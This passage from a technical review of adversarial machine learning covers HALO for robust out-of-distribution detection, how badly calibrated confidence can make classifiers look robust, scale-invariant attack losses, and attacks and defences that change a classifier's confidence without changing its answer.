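HALO (helper-based adversarial OOD detection) trains a single network and adapts TRADES to OOD detection. For a familiar image x, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the loss

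L(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) + γ · L(x̃, ỹ)

and for an outlier x′ they use

KL( p(x′) ‖ uniform ) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x′ + δ) )

The first two terms for familiar images are those of TRADES. The outlier loss has the same structure, but it trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on the clean outlier and penalises any change in those probabilities under attack. Another weight, η, sets how much the outliers count.

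The remaining term, the "helper", doubles a perturbation δ to get x̃ = x + 2δ and labels the result with the class ỹ that a standard network predicts for x + δ. This discourages the network from being more stable than necessary beyond ε, because excess stability can reduce clean accuracy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues included the helper because they expected better accuracy to improve detection.

The table compares the methods with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and l-infinity attacks of up to 8/255. It gives average AUROCs over the unfamiliar datasets CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN, textures and Places365. The detection score is a form of entropy for every method except ATD, which uses its own score.

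| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| ALOE | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| ATD | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| HALO | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These averages leave out a sixth dataset, MNIST, because ATD's results on it are so different from its results on the other five. ATD's AUROC on MNIST was at least 0.95 in every setting, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for HALO. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's discriminator had overfitted to this simple kind of image.

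HALO has the highest AUROC of the robust methods in every column, although it scores lower than plain outlier exposure without an attack. TRADES did slightly better than ALOE on attacked OOD images, which is puzzling because TRADES used no outliers in training, and the two-dimensional example suggests that it should therefore do worse. ALOE's objective alone probably doesn't explain this, since RATIO has essentially the same objective and improved greatly on ordinary adversarial training. The larger perturbations, the different outliers or the shorter training in this comparison may have put ALOE at a disadvantage.

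ATD was also at a disadvantage because the classifier in this comparison was trained without extra data, whereas ATD's developers had originally used a robust classifier trained with a large amount of it. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave both methods extra data and trained them for longer, ATD's average AUROC with both sides attacked rose from 0.40 to 0.52, while HALO's stayed at 0.59.

Increasing HALO's η setting improved detection in all four conditions but slightly lowered clean and robust accuracy. Decreasing its β setting raised clean accuracy and detection without an attack, but lowered the AUROC when both sides were attacked. The choice of detection score mattered less. Replacing the entropy score with ordinary confidence lowered the average AUROC over all six datasets from 0.91 to 0.90 without an attack, and from 0.63 to 0.62 with both sides attacked.

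Increasing the PGD attack in this comparison from 40 to 120 steps barely changed HALO's results, and neither Square Attack nor adversarial examples made for ATD were more effective. These checks are useful, but the attack targeted the ordinary entropy of the prediction, not HALO's exact detection score. The evaluation of CCAT also showed that one kind of attack can miss many errors that others find. The true AUROCs may therefore be lower, and a guarantee would require a proven limit on confidence around OOD images.

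Even these results depend on a simple classification task. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, no method, including HALO, had an AUROC above 0.50 when both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were attacked. They found that the number of classes does not fully explain the drop, and regard larger and more complex datasets as the main unsolved problem.

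## Can badly calibrated confidence make a classifier look robust?

Very high or very low confidence can make a fragile classifier look robust. Most attacks use the classifier's probabilities to decide how to change an input. If those probabilities barely respond to changes, the attack stalls, even though nearby inputs would fool the classifier. Researchers described this effect as early as 2016, and it probably explains a striking result from 2025.

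### How an attack loses its direction

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class of an image a logit of 3 and the other class a logit of 1. PGD follows the slope of the cross-entropy loss. With respect to the correct logit, this slope is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class. The table shows what happens if the developer multiplies or divides both logits by 100. All slopes are with respect to the original logit.

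| | Original | Multiplied by 100 | Divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3 and 1 | 300 and 100 | 0.03 and 0.01 |
| Confidence | 88% | almost exactly 100% | 50.5% |
| Slope of the loss | −0.12 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | −0.005 |

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the middle slope to zero. The attack would still work with a small nonzero slope, because PGD under an l-infinity limit uses only the slope's sign. But zero has no sign, so the attack leaves the pixels unchanged.

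Multiplying both logits by 100 does not move the decision boundary, which lies where the two logits are equal. A perturbation that changes the original logits to 1.9 and 2.1 changes the scaled logits to 190 and 210, so both versions of the classifier give the wrong answer.

Very low confidence causes different problems. Some attacks delete a word or change a few pixels and measure how much the probabilities move. If every probability is within a millionth of 50%, rounding hides much of that movement. With ten classes and nearly uniform probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient also gives all nine wrong classes about the same weight, so the attack moves the input towards their average instead of towards the nearest one. CCAT's flat outputs, which made so many attack runs necessary, are a related case.

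Defensive distillation, a defence proposed in 2015, is an example of the first problem. It trains a network with a high softmax temperature, using another network's probabilities as labels, and then runs it at temperature 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that training at T = 100 increased the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. In the defence's original evaluation on MNIST, an older attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1 and 0.5% at T = 100.

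Carlini and Wagner's own attacks compare the logits directly, without the softmax. They always succeeded, and the perturbation size they needed did not depend on the temperature. Dividing the logits by T also fixed one of the older attacks that had failed, but not the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why that method still failed, so rounding may not have been the only obstacle.

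### The illusion in text classifiers

Developers can also produce extreme confidence by accident, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They first produced it on purpose by changing only the temperature of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The original classifier had 89.0% accuracy and 97.1% mean confidence. One altered version had a mean confidence of 99.98%, and another had 50.00007%. All three versions give the same answer to every text, so they are equally easy to fool.

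Raina and colleagues then tried two ways of making the attacks effective again. The first is ordinary calibration, using temperature scaling on clean validation texts. The second searches for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. In both cases, the attacker uses the rescaled classifier only to find altered texts, then submits them to the original classifier.

The table gives accuracy under four attacks. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS change words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that made the classifier overconfident without anyone intending it.

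| Classifier | Attacker's temperature | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident | Unchanged | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident | Calibrated | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Overconfident | Optimised for attack | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Underconfident | Unchanged | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
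| Underconfident | Calibrated | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| Underconfident | Optimised for attack | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |
| DDi-AT | Unchanged | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi-AT | Calibrated | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| DDi-AT | Optimised for attack | 31.8% | 18.9% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The overconfident classifier seemed up to three times as robust as the original, and ordinary calibration removed nearly all of the difference. Low confidence had a much weaker effect here, and none under BAE. The effect was larger on a news dataset with four classes, where low confidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%.

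Calibration seems to have failed on the underconfident classifier because the search didn't find the right temperature. After calibration, mean confidence was still 50.00004%, although accuracy was 89%. Raina and colleagues point out that the right temperature lies between 0 and 1, a narrow range for gradient descent. Judging from the confidence values, the right temperature was around one millionth. Trying successive powers of ten would probably have found it, so an attacker may not need the slower, attack-based search.

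TextFooler and PWWS first rank the words in a text by their influence on the classifier's output. Raina and colleagues compared these rankings for the original and overconfident classifiers. The average rank correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, so overconfidence largely scrambled the order in which the attacks try words.

The accidental overconfidence came from gradient normalisation, a step in DDi-AT that rescales every weight update to the same length. Mean confidence was 99.97% with this step and 97.0% without it. Adding the step to standard training also raised confidence to almost 100%. For common adversarial training methods that don't use it, calibration barely changed the results. Training with PGD, for example, still had 26% accuracy under DeepWordBug after calibration, so its modest gain over the original classifier was not due to poor calibration.

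### Label smoothing and logit squeezing as substitutes

Adversarial training shrinks the logits, which suggests a shortcut: shrink them directly and skip the expensive attacks. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with strong label smoothing and with logit squeezing, which adds a penalty for large logits to the loss:

L(x, y) + β · (overall size of the logits)

The shortcut worked only when they also added random noise to the training images. One squeezed CIFAR-10 network kept 52.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. But with 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.9%, and they conceded that it was less robust than the adversarially trained model under such attacks.

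A year earlier, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had tested an earlier version of logit squeezing, also with noise. Their stronger attack used more and larger steps and restarted from many random points, up to 10,000 per image on MNIST.

| Dataset and limit | Training | Accuracy, default PGD | Accuracy, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
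| MNIST, 0.3 | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the default attack ranked the two methods in the wrong order. Mosbach and colleagues found that squeezing gave the loss many local maxima around an image, where PGD can get stuck. This problem is separate from rounding, and dividing the logits by a constant would not fix it. Shafahi and colleagues used heavier squeezing and a larger network on CIFAR-10, so these figures do not apply directly to their models.

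Label smoothing alone can exaggerate robustness even more. Fu, Chen and colleagues (*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images with α = 0.9, which gives the correct class a target of 19% and every other class 9%.

| Attack, 8/255 | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 74.8% | 51.2% |
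| PGD, 20 steps, margin between logits | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| PGD with adaptive steps, cross-entropy | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from 20 varied starting points, margin | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| PGD examples made for a standard network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

Rescaling the logits changes the size of the margin's gradient but not its sign, so the attack in the third row should have worked if the logits' small scale were the whole problem. The step size and the starting point made the difference instead. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows in a case study that label smoothing can also hide weaknesses when developers add it to adversarial training.

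### Does training at a high temperature bring robustness?

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) applied a simpler form of the idea behind defensive distillation. They trained networks on ordinary labels at high softmax temperatures, then tested and attacked them at temperature 1. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. "C&W" is an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work.

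| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 36.1% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The 93.0% is not a credible measure of robustness, since the C&W attack cut the same network's accuracy to 36.1% within the same limit. Even 36.1% is probably far too high, because the C&W attack left the network trained at temperature 1 with 19.2% accuracy, although PGD showed that its true robust accuracy was zero.

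Xuan and colleagues argue that their attacks were fair because running them at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. In defensive distillation, however, switching from a high training temperature to temperature 1 is what made the gradients vanish. The sudden jump between temperatures 10 and 30 would fit this explanation. If the logits grow in proportion to the training temperature, a gap of 5 between two logits becomes 50 at temperature 10 and 150 at temperature 30, and exp(−g) rounds to zero once the gap g exceeds about 103. Xuan and colleagues do not report the networks' confidence, which would help settle the question.

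Their explanation is that high temperatures place each image equally far from all the wrong classes, which leaves an untargeted attack without a direction. They acknowledge that the robustness does not hold against targeted attacks, and they count two of AutoAttack's components as targeted in effect. This admission is enough to show that the classifiers are not robust, because the threat model limits the size of the perturbation but not how the attacker finds it. They report no AutoAttack results. In a preliminary experiment, they combined high temperatures with adversarial training, which raised accuracy from 42.6% to 49.2% at best, but they tested this only with 20-step PGD.

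Raina and colleagues found a smaller benefit but have better evidence for it. They trained text classifiers at a temperature of 200 and let the attacker calibrate them before attacking. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was 35.2%, versus 21.1% with normal training, and clean accuracy fell by 1 point. A uniform rescaling of the logits can't explain this gain, although stronger attacks might reduce it.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

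Croce and Hein call AutoAttack's scale-invariant loss the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the other two have 3 and 1, the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. The DLR is positive only if the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one wrong class at a time and also depends on the fourth-largest logit.

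A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues had 81.3% clean accuracy, 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and only 41.2% under the DLR attack. Nearly all of its cross-entropy gradients were exactly zero, and dividing its logits by a large constant made an ordinary PGD attack work again. The adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues had 44.8% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 44.3% under the DLR attack, so the scale of its logits hardly distorts its measured robustness.

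The DLR does not work for a classifier with two classes, such as the one for film reviews, because there is no third logit. Dividing by the gap between the only two logits would give −1 for every right answer and +1 for every wrong one, so the gradient would be zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the logits by the gap between the top two and then applies cross-entropy. It treats the gap as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient does not vanish. In the simplest version, logits of 300 and 100 become 1.5 and 0.5, and confidence drops to 73%, which is low enough to give a usable gradient. The paper chooses the exact scale to minimise rounding errors, and reports stronger attacks than with the DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

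Neither loss helps if the gradient is misleading. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, in which the classifier's output jumps as the image changes. The DLR attack left it with 32.3% accuracy, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced this to 20.4%. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

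## Can an attacker change confidence without changing the answer?

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer, and on standard classifiers a tiny perturbation is enough. Adversarial training makes confidence harder to change but does not prevent the attack. Some of the apparent protection comes from the low confidence of robust models, and temperature scaling would remove that part.

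### The attacker's goals

If a hospital sends every low-confidence scan to a doctor, an attacker can lower the model's confidence in correct answers to overwhelm the doctor with scans that don't need review. When a lender grants loans only if its model is very confident of repayment, an attacker gains by raising the model's confidence in wrong answers. An attacker who wants to damage calibration as much as possible does both.

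Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, state these goals as optimisation problems. Let k be the class the model predicts for the unaltered image x. In every problem, the perturbation δ must stay within the threat model and k must remain the predicted class.

- The underconfidence attack minimises pₖ(x + δ) − max over j ≠ k of pⱼ(x + δ), which is the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
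- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ(x + δ).
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, using the two objectives above.
- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

The maximum miscalibration attack requires knowing which answers are right. If it succeeded completely on a classifier with K classes and accuracy q, every right answer would have a confidence of 1/K and every wrong one 100%. The ECE would then be

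q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K

With 100 classes and 88% accuracy, attacks that change confidence without changing the answer can raise calibration error to 99%. Emde and colleagues prove limits on how far these attacks can raise the error for a given perturbation size.

None of these attacks changes accuracy, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would miss them. But an operator who has the labels to measure accuracy can also use them to compute the ECE, and can see a large drop in mean confidence without any labels. An attacker who alters only a few important inputs would escape both checks.

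Tools that look for traces of an attack in the image or the network detect confidence attacks less reliably than ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested one that analyses the spatial frequencies in the input image. On CIFAR-100, it separated clean images from ordinary Square Attack images with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC was 0.71 for the underconfidence attack and 0.52 for the overconfidence attack.

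### Reversing the ranking on ImageNet

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced the rule of lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones. Its single-step attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases confidence, then changes every value by ε in the direction that moves confidence as intended. If the predicted class changes, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times.

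They measured the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. If confidence ranks the answers at random, the AURC equals the error rate e. The worst possible ranking puts every wrong answer ahead of every right one. The selective risk is then 1 up to a coverage of e and e/c at any higher coverage c, so the AURC is e · (1 − ln e). The table compares these two values with their results on ImageNet, where the attacker has full access to the model.

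| Model | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, averaged | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with AdvProp | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.570 | 0.234 | 0.574 |

At ε = 0.005, the attack almost completely reverses the confidence ranking. If a user accepts only the 20% of EfficientNet's answers with the highest confidence, nearly all of those answers are wrong, although the model's overall accuracy is still 77.7%.

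The column for ε = 0.0005 is less alarming in practice because a change that small, about an eighth of one brightness level, can't be stored in an ordinary image file. A perturbation of 0.005 is just over one level.

The attack is also harder without access to the model. Galil and El-Yaniv built perturbations on their own ten ResNet-50s and used only the predicted class from the target model. At ε = 0.05, the attack still raised the AURC to 0.46 for a ResNet-50 and 0.30 for EfficientNet, both worse than a random ranking.

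Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that adversarial training gives no significant protection, based on a single model (last row of the table). That model was trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples mainly to improve recognition of ordinary images, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to withstand attacks. AdvProp did help against the smaller perturbation, where the AURC rose by 0.07 instead of 0.22, but not against the larger one.

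### What the four attacks do to calibration

Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50s and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, on photographs of objects and on traffic signs. Their black-box attacks adapt Square Attack and see only the model's output probabilities. Their white-box attacks adapt PGD and use the gradients. Both allow changes of up to 0.05, or about 13/255, and each test used 500 images. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 88.1%:

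| Attack | ECE, black-box | Mean confidence, black-box | ECE, white-box | Mean confidence, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 91.6% | 5.2% | 91.6% |
| Underconfidence | 54.0% | 46.5% | 21.3% | 74.7% |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% | 99.6% | 7.2% | 95.1% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 50.2% | 18.7% | 74.6% |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 51.4% | 18.7% | 75.9% |

The white-box attacks look weaker here, but these results understate the danger because an attacker with full access could also run the black-box attack. The PGD version took only ten steps, and when lowering confidence it discarded about 95% of each update to keep the predicted class from changing. The black-box results are therefore a better guide to the risk, whether or not the attacker has full access.

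The overconfidence attack raised the ECE only to 12.4% because overconfidence cannot add more than the error rate. On the vision transformer, the same attack lowered the ECE from 6.4% to 4.3%. That model was initially underconfident, so raising its mean confidence from 88% to 97% brought it closer to its accuracy of 93.5%. An attack that raises a model's confidence in its errors can therefore look like an improvement in calibration, so anyone worried about confident errors has to measure confidence on errors separately.

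The maximum miscalibration attack reached an ECE of 60.6%, far below the theoretical 99%. The attack's objective is a more likely reason than the limited number of iterations, which Obadinma and colleagues blame. They also report that the ECE barely rises after about 500 of the 1,000 iterations. The objective only requires a small lead over the runner-up class, and the search stops once that lead is below 0.01. A prediction split evenly between two classes meets this requirement at 50% confidence, although confidence could be as low as 1% with 100 classes.

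Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from about 80%, the attack needed 6.5 queries on average to lower it by 10 points and 9.8 to raise it by 10. The softmax function probably explains much of this. The log-odds of the predicted class, log(p / (1 − p)), are 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%, so raising confidence requires a change in log-odds 1.5 times as large as lowering it. The number of queries differs by the same factor.

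### Defences and recalibration under attack

Obadinma and colleagues then ran the black-box maximum miscalibration attack against several defences. Three are leading WideResNets from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, by Gowal, Rebuffi, Pang and their respective colleagues. The others are versions of ResNet-50.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.0% | 13.7% | 24.8% |
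| Rebuffi and colleagues | 62.2% | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 63.8% | 18.5% | 21.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Spline recalibration | 87.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial attack on attackers | 88.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

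Recalibration gave no protection against the attack. Temperature scaling and the spline method, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy, both learn their correction from clean images, and that correction is wrong for attacked images.

Two of the best results are less impressive than they look. "Adversarial attack on attackers" slightly alters the output probabilities to mislead query-based attacks, so an attacker with access to the original logits could ignore it. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues propose, moves all confidences into a narrow, high range, typically above 80%. For a model with 88% accuracy, this keeps the ECE low whatever the attacker does. But wrong answers also get at least 80% confidence, and the method appears to preserve the order of the predictions, so it cannot repair a ranking that the attack has reversed.

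Their other proposal is to train on images from the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, with the correct labels. This did worse than ordinary adversarial training, though it reduced accuracy less. It may have done worse partly because it trains against their weak white-box attack. Ordinary adversarial training also used perturbations twice as large.

The ECE of the three leaderboard models rose by only 2 to 11 points, even though the attack allowed perturbations of almost 13/255 and their developers had trained them for 8/255. Obadinma and colleagues still call them unsuitable for tasks that need good calibration, because their ECE is high even without an attack. If the cause is underconfidence, as in most published robust models, temperature scaling could fix much of that. It might also make the models easier to attack, because raising their confidence gives an attacker more room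 to lower it. If the model by Pang and colleagues is underconfident, its mean confidence on clean images is about 45%, compared with 92% for the standard model.

### The case that adversarial training protects confidence

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training already defends against these attacks, so developers need no special defence. They make a separate argument for each direction.

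With two classes, uncertainty is greatest on the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 50%. Adversarial training keeps attackers from pushing images across the boundary, so it should also keep them from maximizing uncertainty. An attacker who wants to raise confidence to a given level must increase it by more, because a robust model starts out less confident.

A model can keep its answer under every allowed perturbation while its confidence falls from 95% to 51%. Lower initial confidence also does not mean that an attacker can change it by less.

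The two models in the example with two normal distributions differ only in their confidence, so the example shows how much low confidence alone can limit an attacker. Suppose the attacker can shift x by up to 0.5 but must keep the answer the same. The gap between the lowest and highest confidence the attacker can reach averages 19 percentage points for the ordinary model and 16 for the adversarially trained one. Temperature scaling on clean inputs removes this small advantage because it makes the two models identical. Even before scaling, the adversarially trained model has no advantage far from the boundary. At x = 2, the attacker can move its confidence between 82% and 92%, but can move the ordinary model's only between 95% and 99%.

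Ledda and colleagues tested their claim on 23 RobustBench models, using a 150-step PGD attack at the usual limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To raise confidence, they minimised the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class it already predicted. To lower confidence, they replaced that class with a uniform distribution over all classes. Averaging their results over the models gives the following gaps in percentage points, calculated as accuracy minus confidence, so a positive gap means underconfidence.

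| | Attack lowers confidence | No attack | Attack raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 15 models | 27.7 | 19.1 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet, 8 models | 22.5 | 11.5 | −8.0 |

An attacker can therefore move the gap by about 10 points in either direction on CIFAR-10, and by 11 points down or almost 20 up on ImageNet. These shifts are far smaller than the 45-point drop in mean confidence that Obadinma and colleagues caused in a standard model, although they used larger perturbations and a different dataset. Ledda and colleagues included no standard models, so their tables do not show how much adversarial training helped.

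On most CIFAR-10 models, the overconfidence attack brought confidence closer to accuracy, because the models had started so underconfident. But it worsened the calibration of the four older ResNets on ImageNet, which ended up overconfident by 12 to 28 points.

The main measure Ledda and colleagues use, the uncertainty span, is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can reach for an image. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can range from 0 to 2.30, the average span went from 0.34 for the best model to 0.92 for the worst. This range excludes a model by Kang and colleagues, whose results they mark as unreliable because the model's design hinders gradient-based attacks.

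They report a slight correlation between robust accuracy and a narrow span, but in their tables a narrow span correlates much more strongly with underconfidence. Across the 14 models, its rank correlation is about 0.84 with underconfidence and only 0.44 with robust accuracy. The five models with the narrowest spans are also the five most underconfident on clean images. For example, a ResNet-18 by Addepalli and colleagues has the narrowest span and is underconfident by 39 points, but its robust accuracy is just 52%. So models score well on span partly by being unsure of everything, and a model that gave every class the same probability would have a perfect score.

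Good robust accuracy does not stop an attacker from changing a classifier's confidence. A model by Xu and colleagues withstands 64% of ordinary attacks but has the widest span. Ledda and colleagues also used it to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images of unfamiliar classes. When they raised its confidence on the unfamiliar images, its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.35. The AUROCs of five other robust models fell to between 0.64 and 0.68.

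### The case that it does not

In *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) find that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks. They introduce two new attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged. One makes the model uncertain between two classes, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads the uncertainty over all classes. ConfSmooth can lower confidence further when there are many classes. A tie between two classes can leave confidence at 50%, while an even spread over ten lowers it to 10%.

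They tested the attacks on six architectures, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and on seven datasets, including ImageNet, radar images and medical scans. Their attack did more damage than the best earlier one in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and architecture.

Much of the disagreement between Martínez-Martínez and colleagues and Ledda and colleagues is about the standard of comparison. Ledda and colleagues compare robust models with undefended ones, and the evidence suggests that the robust models are safer. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ask whether an attacker can still lower a robust model's confidence, and the measurements by Ledda and colleagues also show that this is possible.

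The two groups also define the attack differently, since Ledda and colleagues do not require the predicted class to stay the same. Their attempts to lower confidence may therefore change the predicted class of some images and reduce accuracy. Lower accuracy shrinks the gap between accuracy and confidence, so the 27.7 points in the table may understate how far confidence fell.

The main disagreement is over whether developers need a defence designed for confidence attacks. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues have more direct evidence because they built such a defence and compared it with ordinary adversarial training, while Ledda and colleagues tested only existing robust models. A fairer test would first calibrate every model on clean images, so that low confidence isn't mistaken for robustness, and then measure how far an attacker can move each model's confidence without changing its answer.

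### Training against underconfidence attacks

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose a defence, Underconfidence Adversarial Training, that replaces the usual attack in adversarial training with their two underconfidence attacks. The network learns from images that the attacks have changed to make it less confident but not wrong. On CIFAR-10, the defence withstood all the underconfidence attacks better than the alternatives did. Against ordinary attacks, it was at least as robust as standard adversarial training and needed half as many gradient steps. This is plausible, since an attack that makes a model almost equally confident in two classes moves the image most of the way to the decision boundary.

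Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, take a similar approach. Their attack looks for a perturbation that minimises

L(p(x + δ), y) + λ · L(p(x + δ), uniform)

where L is the cross-entropy and y the correct class. The first term favours the correct answer and the second an even spread. The sum is lowest when the correct class has a probability of (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ). With ten classes and λ = 5, that is 25%, against 8.3% for every other class. A larger λ would lower the confidence further but leave a smaller margin, and more images would end up in the wrong class.

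Because the first term uses the correct class rather than the predicted one, the attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In one example, a network classified an image of a mosque as a water tower with 67% confidence. After the attack, it classified the image correctly, with 4.7% confidence.

Inverse Adversarial Training adds these images to the training data with their correct labels. Cheng and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it resisted their underconfidence attack best. Ordinary adversarial training gave some protection, while CCAT, which trains for low confidence on perturbed images, was more vulnerable. Combining the two kinds of adversarial training kept the robustness of the ordinary kind and resisted the underconfidence attack about as well as the inverse method alone.

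This evidence comes from an unfinished preprint, whose tables comparing the attack with the earlier one by Obadinma and colleagues are still blank. The two groups disagree on whether an attack can succeed without access to the target network. Cheng and colleagues found that perturbations made for one network did not make another underconfident. Obadinma and colleagues lowered a ResNet's mean confidence from 92% to 73% with perturbations made for a vision transformer, though they allowed larger changes.

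### Attacks on graph networks

Confidence attacks also work on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. The attacker adds or removes links instead of changing pixels. For example, a fraudster might link their account to both honest and fraudulent accounts, so that the model still labels it as fraud but its confidence falls from 99% to 60%, which is too low to trigger an automatic block.

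Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, found that the underconfidence objective of Obadinma and colleagues works poorly here. Changing a single link can make the runner-up overtake the predicted class, and the gap between those two classes can be small without probability being spread evenly across all classes. Dang, Zhang and colleagues instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, favour links that are unlikely to change the predicted class, and try to restore that class if it does change. This raised the ECE substantially while preserving accuracy.

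Their theory suggests that accurate models and tasks with many classes are more vulnerable. In the extreme case, where an attacker lowers the confidence of every prediction to 1/K for K classes, the ECE equals the accuracy minus 1/K, which grows with both the accuracy and the number of classes.

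## Which training methods aim at calibration and robustness together?

Temperature scaling, applied after training, takes the least compute of the methods for correcting an adversarially trained classifier's confidence. A single temperature can correct confidence on clean inputs or on attacked ones, but generally not on both. Other methods change the training itself, through softer labels, an extra loss term or a different kind of output. For most of these, there is good evidence of better calibration or of better robustness, but little evidence of both together.

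### One temperature for clean and attacked inputs

In the example with two normal distributions, adversarial training gives the model a slope of 1. That slope is right for attacked inputs, but clean inputs need a slope of 2. Dividing the logits by T divides the slope by T. The table shows mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Temperature | Slope | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
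|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10.6 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | −4.2 | +6.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +10.5 |

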